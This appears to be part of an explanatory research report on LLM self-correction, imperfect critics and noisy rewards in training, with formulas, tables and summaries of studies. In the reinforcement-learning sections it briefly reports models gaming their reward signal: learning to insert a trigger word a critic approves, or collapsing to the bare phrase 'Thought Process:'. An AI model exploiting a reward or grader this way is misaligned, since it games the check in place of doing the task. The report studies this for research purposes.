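Yang and colleagues tested the theory with eight models and eight datasets covering arithmetic, coding, following instructions and general knowledge. They estimated a₀, c and γ from one round, drew the predicted curve, and compared it with the results of five actual rounds of asking the question again. The curves matched closely, though they judged this from graphs rather than with an error measure. They also set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% by choosing which initial answers to give it, and it ended up at the same accuracy each time.

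That is good support for the formula in one fairly favourable setting. The researchers ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset. They gave the model only its latest answer, so for any single question the Markov assumption held by design. They didn't test outside feedback or an explicit critic. Adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt made Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fall towards a lower limit, which is consistent with the theory.

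The formula gives a ceiling for a given pair of rates, but a different prompt or model has different rates. One paper therefore goes too far in claiming that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" because the limits it found were not very high.

The formula also predicts accuracy reasonably well when the model can see the whole conversation. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) followed each question with nine repeats of "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". They estimated the rates on 80% of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. After "Think again" on maths questions, the prediction for the tenth turn was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

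The long-run forecasts are less well supported. Gemini's accuracy under the "Are you sure?" prompt was forecast to fall eventually from 41.4% to 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy measured in ten turns was 36.4%, so most of the forecast fall was not observed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose from about 10% to 12%. A rise from a low start fits the theory, but these were multiple-choice questions, and a score below chance will also rise if the model switches answers at random.

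*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and compares its predicted limits with actual results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on five maths benchmarks. The predictions were off by 2.9 points on average. The error was at most 0.1 points on three benchmarks, so it averaged about 7 points on the other two.

### Why the rates drift

Even if every question has constant rates, the averages change because revision changes which answers are wrong. Suppose a model has 30 wrong answers, and each round of revision has a 60% chance of fixing each of 15 of them and can't fix the other 15. On average, the first round fixes 9 of the 30, so c is 30%. The second fixes 3.6 of the remaining 21, or 17%, and the third fixes 8%, because a growing share of the remaining errors can't be fixed.

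*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes a similar explanation for differences between models. In its tests, two weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. Its "error depth hypothesis" is that strong models avoid shallow mistakes, so the errors they do make are harder to correct. If that's right, a model's later rounds should resemble a stronger model's first round, with a lower c and a higher starting accuracy. Both make further gains harder.

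Differences between questions can also make accuracy change direction over repeated rounds. Suppose a model answers two groups of 50 questions. In the first group, it starts with 20 right answers, and each round of revision repairs half the wrong answers and spoils none of the right ones. In the second, it starts with 50 right answers, but revision usually misleads it, with c = 0.05 and γ = 0.15.

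| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right in the first group | 20 | 35 | 42.5 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 50 |
| Right in the second group | 50 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 | 12.5 |
| Total right | 70 | 77.5 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 73.9 | 62.5 |
| Forecast from the first round | 70 | 77.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 82.4 |

Accuracy peaks after two rounds and eventually falls below where it started, because the gains come faster than the losses. A developer who measured only the first round would wrongly forecast a steady climb to 82%.

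Reitich tested whether knowing that an answer is right or wrong is enough to predict the result of the next step. Mistral solved synthetic maths problems, then solved them again after seeing a solution from Llama 3.2. Qwen 2.5 then replaced any answers it judged wrong. If knowing this is enough, the rates at which each step corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones should together predict the final accuracy. With one set of rates for all the problems, the prediction missed by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the most complex arithmetic. Separate rates for each type of problem cut those errors to 2 and 6 points. The two steps were different operations, so this isn't quite a test of repeated revision, but it suggests that much of the prediction error comes from mixing different types of problem.

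An answer's history can matter too. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) follows texts through up to eight revisions, with a program reporting the remaining errors each time. Whether a model repeated earlier outputs in the first four revisions helped predict its success in the next four, even after adjusting for the current error.

### When accepted answers leave the loop

The recurrence assumes that every answer goes through every round. Many systems instead stop revising an answer once the critic accepts it, and this changes the calculation considerably. Let x be the chance that an answer which is right now ends up right, and y the same chance for an answer which is wrong now. If the rates are constant and each verdict is independent of earlier ones,

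x = (1 − f) + f[(1 − D)x + Dy]

y = s[Rx + (1 − R)y]

The critic accepts a right answer with probability 1 − f, and the answer then stays right. Otherwise the model revises the answer, which may make it wrong, and the critic judges the result afresh. If the critic accepts a wrong answer, that answer stays wrong.

With the rates from the hundred-answer example (s = 0.75, f = 0.05, R = 0.40, D = 0.75), x is 98.2% and y is 53.6%. A model that starts at 80% ends at 89.3%. One that starts at 95% ends at 96.0%, although the first round alone would lower it to 92.9%. The break-even starting accuracy rises from 89% to 97%. The critic now checks most right answers only once instead of in every round, and later rounds can repair answers that an earlier revision made wrong.

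The assumption that verdicts are independent is weak. A critic that wrongly flags an answer once is likely to flag it again, and Samanta and colleagues show how much damage that can do. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six benchmarks of maths, science and common sense. In their method, Thought-ICS, a model writes its reasoning one step at a time and then judges its own answer. If it judges the answer wrong, it identifies the first step it considers faulty. The system discards that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the last remaining step.

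The models were fairly good at finding the faulty step. Going by where a consensus of three stronger models placed the first error, 60–80% of restarts came before it, compared with 30–45% when the model had written its reasoning as continuous text. Restarts that kept no errors were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer as those that did. When an answer key was used to decide when to revise, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 22% to 63% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, but only from 5% to 12% on AIME, a maths competition where guessing rarely works.

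When the models judged their own answers, the results were much worse. The share of wrong answers they flagged rose from round to round, but the share of right answers they left alone collapsed. Overall verdict accuracy hid this problem because it stayed between about 60% and 80% for most models. The collapse could have happened even if the models didn't get worse at judging, because the answers they accepted left the loop. Later rounds therefore contained harder problems and right answers that the same model had already flagged, perhaps several times.

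Samanta and colleagues tried to fix this by sampling nine verdicts per round. They tested continuing the revision when at least one, most, or all nine verdicts were "wrong". The last column shows the starting accuracy at which the whole loop, treated as one round, would fix as many answers as it damaged.

| Rule for continuing | s | f | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even start |
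| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One verdict | 68.3% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| Any of nine | 94.6% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| Majority of nine | 70.2% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine | 34.7% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

The models' first answers were right about 52% of the time on average, so all four rules would lower accuracy at that starting point. Requiring all nine verdicts to agree did the least damage, mostly because it led to fewer revisions. Majority voting barely improved on a single verdict because a model asked nine times mostly repeated its mistakes. If its mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have raised sensitivity to about 88% and cut false alarms to about 14%.

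What did help was looking at how the loop ended.

| How the loop ended | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model accepted its answer | 2.5% | 6.4% | 72% |
| It judged the answer wrong but found no faulty step | 51.3% | 2.0% | 4% |
| It ran out of rounds | 77.4% | 5.4% | 7% |

The paper subtracts the first percentage from the second to get a "net lift", but the two percentages are shares of different groups, so the break-even figure is a better guide. When the rounds run out, returning the first answer is more accurate than returning the last one if more than about 7% of first answers in that group were right. Samanta and colleagues therefore went back to the first answer in both of the unresolved cases. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME, step-by-step first answers scored 61%. Self-correction scored 30% without this safeguard and 63% with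 it.

Averaged across all the models and benchmarks, correction scored about 0.7 points below the step-by-step first answers without the safeguard and about 1.3 points above them with it. Most of the paper's larger gains over ordinary reasoning come from writing the first answer in steps, which added 6.5 points before any correction.

### When to stop

Most systems stop after a fixed number of rounds. This is sensible if the rates are constant and the first round helps, because the gains shrink quickly. The model in the first table that starts at 70% gains 5.5, 3.6, 2.3, 1.5 and 1.0 points in its first five rounds. The first three rounds account for 73% of the total gain possible with unlimited rounds.

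Wang and colleagues give a formula for the number of rounds needed to reach a target accuracy τ. Setting aₜ = τ and solving for t gives

t = log((L − τ)/(L − a₀)) / log(1 − c − γ)

rounded up. It applies when τ lies between the starting accuracy and the limit. The same model needs 3 rounds to reach 80% and 8 to reach 85%, and it never reaches 90%.

One method in their experiments simply has the model rethink its previous answer. On 500 competition maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 75.2% to 85.4% with a maximum of 8 rounds, but only to 88.2% with 64. The stronger QwQ-32B started at 94.2%, reached 94.6% with a maximum of 8 rounds and fell to 93.8% with 64.

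Wang and colleagues also skip revision on questions where a model's estimated chance of being right is already above its limit. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a maximum of 8 rounds, their full system scored 95.0% on the same problems, compared with 91.2% without this gate and the stopping rule, and used 20% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process). The system relies on a separate model trained to score mathematical reasoning, so it is not intrinsic self-correction.

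Picking the best round after the fact is unreliable because accuracy on small test sets fluctuates from round to round. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of ambiguous pronouns started at 18.3%, then went to 19.2%, 18.3%, 17.5%, 20.0% and 16.7% over five rounds. Stopping after round four would give the best score on those questions but might not help on new ones.

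A safer approach is to choose the number of rounds on one set of questions and check that choice on another, measuring c and γ in each round. If c falls or γ rises in the second round, the forecast based on the first round is too optimistic. The developer should then stop at the last round in which corrections clearly outnumber corruptions.

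## Why can a critic too weak for revising still be good enough for training?

In theory, a critic can help to train a model if it objects to wrong answers even slightly more often than to right ones (Youden's index J above zero). Training combines thousands of verdicts, so random mistakes mostly cancel out, whereas revision acts on a single verdict about a single answer, with no others to offset a mistake. However, real critics' mistakes often follow a pattern, so they may not cancel out in training either.

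### Learning from unreliable labels

A program that learns to sort examples into two categories can learn an accurate rule even when some of its training labels are wrong. In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved this for labels that are each wrong independently with probability η, as long as η is below one half. Their method uses an amount of data that grows as 1/(1 − 2η)².

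To see why, take a candidate rule that puts a share e of examples in the wrong category. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, so

share of disagreements = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η)

A perfect rule disagrees only with the wrong labels, which are a share η of the total. While η is below one half, every worse rule disagrees more often, so the program can look for the rule with the fewest disagreements. The wrong labels multiply the gap in disagreement rates between a good rule and a bad one by 1 − 2η. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one-fifth as wide takes 25 times as much data.

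Most critics don't make both kinds of mistake equally often. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues covered that case in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), where they showed that learning is possible if the two error rates add up to less than one. For a critic that labels answers right or wrong, the rates are 1 − s, the share of wrong answers it misses, and f, the share of right answers it flags. The condition is therefore

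(1 − s) + f < 1, which is the same as s − f > 0

or J > 0. Their method adjusts the training objective so that, on average, it equals what correct labels would have given. The adjustment matters when the rates are very unequal. A critic that misses 70% of errors and never raises a false alarm has a J of 0.3, but it labels most wrong answers "right", so a program that simply copied its labels would learn to approve everything.

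If the critic is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, J equals 1 − 2η, and the data needed grows as 1/J².

| Critic's accuracy | J | Data needed, relative to perfect labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

### One critic, two uses

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a critic judges them all with 60% accuracy on both the right and the wrong ones.

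| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic approves | 540 | 40 |
| Critic objects | 360 | 60 |

Six out of seven objections are false alarms. If revision repairs 30% of flagged errors and spoils 50% of flagged right answers, as in an earlier example, it repairs 18 answers and spoils 180, so accuracy drops from 90% to 73.8%. At those rates, the critic would have to be 93.75% accurate for revision to break even.

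If a developer instead uses the same verdicts to choose training data and keeps only the 580 approved answers, 93.1% of them are right, compared with 90% before filtering. The false alarms remove 360 correct answers but don't make any of them wrong, and the model can always write more. In general, filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − f)/(1 − s), which is above 1 exactly when J is above zero, whatever the model's initial accuracy.

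Averaging over many verdicts adds to this advantage. Say the model has two methods for some type of problem, one that works and one that doesn't, and a critic that is right 60% of the time judges 1,000 answers from each. It will approve about 600 answers from the good method and 400 from the bad one. The standard deviation of that difference is only about 22, so the critic will almost certainly rank the good method higher, even though about 800 of its 2,000 verdicts are wrong. With ten answers from each method, the expected difference would be 2 and the standard deviation about 2.2, so the ranking would often be wrong.

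Samanta and colleagues found that a critic asked about a single answer many times mostly repeats its mistakes, so repeated asking doesn't bring the same benefit. This reasoning doesn't cover combining different critics.

Training doesn't always work with a weaker critic than revision needs, though. A critic no better than chance can still help a weak enough model revise, but its J is zero, so the model can't learn anything from its verdicts.

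### Filtering a model's own data

Models increasingly train on text that other models wrote, which can cause model collapse, a drop in performance as errors in the generated data build up. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a critic has to be to prevent this. In their theory, a model puts an unlimited number of examples into two categories, a critic discards some of them, and a simple classifier trains on the rest. Let φ be the share of correctly labelled examples that the critic keeps, and ψ the share of wrongly labelled ones. The new classifier becomes perfect if the first model's error rate is below

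1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if the error rate is above it. The switch is that abrupt because unlimited data averages away all the random variation.

In this report's terms, φ is 1 − f, ψ is 1 − s, and the first model's error rate is 1 − p. The condition then rearranges to

p(1 − f) > (1 − p)(1 − s)

which just means that right examples outnumber wrong ones in the data that the critic keeps. Initial accuracy is back in the formula. With a critic that does no better than chance, the first model must be right more than half the time. With a 60% accurate critic, it needs only 40%. A model that starts at 30% would fail even with that critic, because only 39% of the approved examples would be right.

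Filtering with a critic whose J is above zero always improves the data, but may not improve it enough. Noisy-label theory has no such limit because its methods also use the examples the critic rejects, which a filter discards. The limit is probably stricter for two categories than for open-ended questions. With only two labels, all the wrong examples of a kind have the same label, whereas if wrong answers to an open-ended question are scattered, the right one can be the most common without being a majority.

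Feng and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks: predicting the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) and summarising news with Llama-2. In the eigenvalue task, the model proposed 50 candidate answers per matrix. The best candidate was accurate to within 1% for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%. A critic that selected better candidates could therefore improve the results a lot. On both tasks, training on unfiltered data produced a model worse than the one that had generated the data, while even imperfect filtering could produce a better one. In the summarising task, selection by the stronger Llama-3 led to worse results than selection by Llama-2 itself, so a stronger model isn't automatically a better critic.

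Something similar holds when a classifier labels new examples for itself. In *Self-Training of Halfspaces with Generalization Guarantees under Massart Mislabeling Noise Model*, Hadjadj, Amini and colleagues (2021) treat this as learning from an imperfect expert. They let the error rate vary from example to example, as long as it averages below one half. Their method accepts only the classifier's most confident labels, and they prove that it never does worse than the classifier it started with. They also cite earlier experiments in which less careful self-labelling gained little or did harm, depending on how good the first classifier was.

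### Reinforcement learning with an unreliable critic

Developers now train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a critic scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The critic is typically a program that compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when its scores are sometimes wrong. They studied GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, which repeats four steps:

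1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. The critic gives each answer a reward of 1 if it approves and 0 if it objects.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

A right answer earns 1 − f on average, and a wrong one earns 1 − s. The difference is s − f, or J. A critic that is generally lenient or generally strict raises or lowers both averages, and step 3 removes that common part. Let a be the share of the model's answers to a question that are right, k the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Then, with a single way of being right and a single way of being wrong,

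da/dt = k × (J/σ) × a²(1 − a)²

(Rad and colleagues write the equation for the share of wrong answers, which reverses the sign.) As long as a is between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive. If J is above zero, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If J is zero, accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is below zero, accuracy falls towards 0%. Initial accuracy affects only the speed. Learning is slow when the model almost always or almost never gets the question right. If the model never gets it right, learning can't start because training has no right answers to reinforce.

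The paper's title refers to the claim that a noisy critic changes the rate of learning but not its fate. At a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect critic. This slowdown is smaller than the 1/J² in the theory of noisy labels, because the equation describes only the average push on the model. It leaves out the chance variation from judging a limited number of answers, which is the source of the square.

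The equation rests on three strong assumptions: the critic's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right, training moves in very small steps on freshly written answers, and accuracy on each question changes independently of the others. "Fate" also refers to the result of unlimited training with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers often add such a penalty, called a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that accuracy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, at a level that depends on J, so noise does change the final accuracy.

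They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the test results. The table gives the model's accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Before training, its accuracy was about 12.8%.

| J | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
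| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction every time. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, when accuracy under the noisier critics was still well below the level reached with a perfect one, so it can't confirm that the noisy runs would have caught up. The length limit on answers may also have contributed to the collapse in the last row. The software gave zero reward to answers that ran over the limit, so if failing models wrote longer answers, J would have fallen even further.

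The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine how well training works, since rejecting right answers did less harm than approving wrong ones. σ explains this better than the result on the late stages of training that Rad and colleagues connect it with. At 12.8% accuracy, a critic that approves no wrong answers and few right ones gives out very few rewards, so σ is small and each reward counts for more. By the equation, the initial push is more than twice as strong as with the lenient critic. The late-stage result favors the lenient critic instead, because in it learning ends up faster when the critic never rejects a right answer.

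### How random errors work out in practice

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of unreliable critics in reinforcement learning, published up to September 2026. Researchers in this field call a missed error (an approved wrong answer) a false positive and a false alarm (a rejected right answer) a false negative.

Most critics in use have a J well above zero. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and approved no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model acting as critic rejected 16.2% of right answers and approved 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

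Random errors mostly slow learning down. An experiment by Lv and colleagues, included in the review, closely matches the 60% critic above. They reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Because they reversed every verdict on a chosen question, J was −1 on 40% of the questions and 1 on the rest. A model that learned each question separately would have got steadily worse on the reversed ones. Qwen's learning evidently carried over between questions, so the errors could cancel out across questions as well as within them.

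Other results fit less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although a J of 0.4 should only slow learning. In one set of experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

Rewards that carry no information can also appear to work. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may amplify habits the Qwen model already had, or the model may have seen the test questions before, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from the first 60% of their text. Either way, a rise in this model's score isn't good evidence that a critic is informative. This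 is a concern for the whole field, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

### Errors that don't cancel out

Random reversals are convenient to study, but a real test suite that passes a wrong program will pass it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) measured how these repeated errors affect training by training the same small coding model on the same 250 Python tasks with each of two critics. One was the tasks' original test suite, with about three tests per task, and the other was a set of about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the criteria for judging it.

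The weak tests approved many programs that failed the extra tests. On tasks that an audit had identified as leaky before training, these programs made up 45.9% of approved attempts, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Training rewards were 8.4 points higher with the weak tests. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.2 points higher, and the gap was at most 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

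The weak tests did no damage because, when a group of answers contains both a right program and a wrong one that passes the tests, both get the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. The tests mostly failed to discourage mistakes that the model was already making. The untrained model produced largely the same wrong outputs, and the share of these mistakes among approved programs didn't grow during training.

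This result is reassuring but limited. Both versions of the model improved by less than 3 points on new tasks from the same collection, so a difference of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the gain. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the main experiment ran for 400 steps. A full check of the false approvals for the main model also found that only about half of the approved programs were wrong. The rest had failed because of problems with the extra tests or the way they were run.

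The damage is far greater when the model can learn to trigger a false approval. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues used an arithmetic critic that approved any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct critic. If few answers contain the word at first, the critic's J is close to 1, so measuring J before training would not reveal the problem. But the model can't make every answer right at will, so a method that is right 80% of the time receives less reward than one that is always approved. As the model learns to include the word, more of its wrong answers contain it, and J falls. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because the reward was too low.

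Similar things happen with critics that nobody has tampered with. One language model used as a critic tended to approve answers that opened with a typical reasoning phrase. After another model was trained on its judgments, 94% of that model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study in the review, critics with 81% accuracy or less left the trained model worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. An accuracy of 81% would have been more than enough if the errors had been random. A critic's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value for training unless its errors are close to random.

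### When the critic is the model itself

A model that judges its own answers is likely to approve the mistakes it rates most plausible. The clearest example is a method in which the model answers a question many times and the critic approves the most common answer. If that answer is right, the critic makes no mistakes on the question, and J is 1. If it's wrong, the critic rejects every right answer and approves some wrong ones, so J is negative. Either way, training makes the model more likely to give the answer that was already most common.

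A critic's overall accuracy can be high even when J is negative on most questions. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was right on only 37% of questions at the start of training, so J was negative on the other 63%. Yet 92% of the rewards were correct because, even when the most common answer was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it and so were correctly marked wrong.

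This kind of training can still help for a while. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems. A model can often answer a question correctly without doing so every time, and strengthening its most likely answers makes it more consistent. But in one large comparison on full-sized training sets, every reward of this kind led to collapse within about 1,000 steps. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the rewards themselves kept rising.

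More data doesn't fix errors of this sort. Zhu and colleagues trained models on answer keys built from the models' own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. A correction for noisy rewards, of the kind Natarajan and colleagues proposed, failed even when given the true error rates, because it was designed for errors that don't depend on the question. Checking the labels again was the only remedy that worked.

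A weak critic can be useful if its information comes from outside the model. In one study, a tool checked the model's answers, but only 25–39% of its approvals were correct. Giving approved answers more weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every rejected answer did harm.

Critics can also get worse as the model they judge improves. One critic without access to an answer key caught 68% of the errors made by weaker models but only 17% of those made by stronger ones. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a critic's two error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

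### A weak critic of research proposals

For some tasks, no program can check the answer, and the best available critic may be barely better than chance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies one such task, judging proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who said they were strongly confident.

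The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the benchmark's choices. If a developer used Fable 5 to choose between a proposal and its revision, and it was about as accurate as on these pairs, it would pick the worse one two times in five. Its J would be 0.2, so training on its choices would take about 25 times as many comparisons as training on a perfect judge's, if its errors were random.

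Neither condition is safe to assume. With so few pairs, the judge's measured accuracy is uncertain by about 10 points either way. At 70% accuracy the judge would need only about 6 times the data, and at 50% no amount would be enough. Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that the models' errors follow a pattern. When two proposals address the same question, the models seem to put too much weight on how closely each one answers it. Training on those verdicts would presumably teach a model to write proposals that stick closely to the question, whether or not they are better research.

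The low scores may be partly due to the test conditions. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently couldn't search the web.

A model that does well on other tasks may still judge proposals poorly. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on *TASTE*, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's other scores that its J on this task is above zero.

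## How should a critic's objection be weighed against the original answer?

On a yes/no question, one critic's objection should overturn an answer only if the critic is right more often than the model that wrote the answer. When two critics both object, they can outweigh a more accurate model, but only if they tend to make different mistakes. Language models share many of their mistakes, and they often give an objection more weight than the critic's accuracy justifies.

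### Two workers labelling the same item

Crowdsourcing companies face a similar problem. They pay strangers to label images or texts without knowing which ones are careful, so they give each item to several workers and combine the labels. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model of this process in 1979. It describes each worker by how likely they are to choose each possible label for each true label, and assumes that workers' mistakes are independent for a given true label.

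For a critic that labels answers "right" or "wrong", the table has only two free numbers, the sensitivity s and the false-alarm rate f. The simpler one-coin model gives each worker a single accuracy a, whatever the true label. Li and Yu (2014) point out in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that the theory of noisy training labels makes the same assumptions about errors. But a crowdsourcing company has several labels for each item and can combine them before acting on any.

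In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that the best way to combine independent votes on a yes/no question is to give each vote a weight of

log(a/(1 − a))

This follows from Bayes' rule. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, a "yes" from a worker with accuracy a multiplies the odds of "yes" by a/(1 − a), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. On a log scale, each vote adds or subtracts a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 0.41 for a worker who is right 60% of the time, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. A worker who guesses at random gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so a "yes" from that worker counts as evidence for "no". If one label is more common than the other, the total also needs a term for that, which *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (Li, Yu and Zhou, 2013) includes.

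Now suppose an author with accuracy p has answered the question and a critic with accuracy a disagrees. Before the objection, the odds that the answer is right are p/(1 − p). Afterwards they are

(p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − a)/a)

These odds fall below 1 exactly when a is greater than p. This is the same threshold found earlier by counting gains and losses for a revision that flips the answer.

If the author is right 90% of the time, the odds that an answer is correct start at 9 to 1. An objection from a critic who is right 80% of the time divides those odds by 4, leaving 2.25 to 1 in favour of the answer. An objection from a second 80% critic, whose errors are independent of the first's, divides them by 4 again to 0.56 to 1, so the answer is probably wrong. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such answers.

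| Critics who object | Right answers | Wrong answers | Odds that the answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 576 | 4 | 144 to 1 |
| One of the two | 288 | 32 | 9 to 1 |
| Both | 36 | 64 | 0.56 to 1 |

Flipping only the answers that both critics object to raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8%, while flipping every answer that one particular critic objects to lowers it to 80%. If the critics disagree, their votes cancel out, and the odds that the original answer is correct return to 9 to 1.

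Two critics who both object can overturn this author's answer only if each is more than 75% accurate. At 70%, their combined weight is 1.69, less than the author's 2.20, so the answer should stand.

On questions with more than two options, it matters whether critics suggest the same alternative. Suppose there are four options and everyone's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. If the two 80% critics independently choose the same alternative, the odds of the original answer against that alternative are only 0.19 to 1, because two independent mistakes would rarely coincide. Agreement therefore counts heavily against the original answer, but giving it that much weight is very misleading if the critics tend to make the same mistakes.

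### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

These weights require each worker's accuracy, which a company usually doesn't know. It can estimate accuracy from the labels alone with a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Take the majority label for each item as a first guess.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy by how often that worker agrees with the current guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, using those accuracies to weight the votes.
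4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

It may seem odd that this can work with no answer key, but independent workers' rates of agreement reveal their accuracies. If two workers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree on a share g of the items, then

2g − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The 90% author agrees with each 80% critic on 74% of items, and the critics agree with each other on 68%. The left-hand side is therefore 0.48 for each pair that includes the author and 0.36 for the two critics. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64, so p is 90%. (The other solution, 10%, would mean that all three are usually wrong.)

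Majority voting is simpler and also does well in large groups. Li and colleagues proved that if M independent workers label every item and their average accuracy w is above one half, the majority's expected error rate is at most exp(−2M(w − ½)²). For 25 workers with an average accuracy of 80%, this bound is 1.1%. If the average is below one half, adding workers makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. The bound is loose for small groups. For the author and two critics above, it is about 51%, but the actual error rate is 7.2%.

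Weighting helps most when accuracies differ widely. If the author is right 90% of the time and two critics are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the critics. A weighted vote keeps the author's answer and stays at 90%. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, describe a case where most workers guess at random. Majority voting then keeps failing no matter how many workers take part, while the error rate of a version of EM shrinks exponentially. They also found that majority voting is more robust when the statistical model's assumptions are wrong.

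### When critics share mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Suppose the two 80% critics are copies of the same model and always give the same verdict. The calculation above would then estimate the critics' accuracy at 100% and the author's at only 74%, because it treats the critics' agreement as evidence that they are right.

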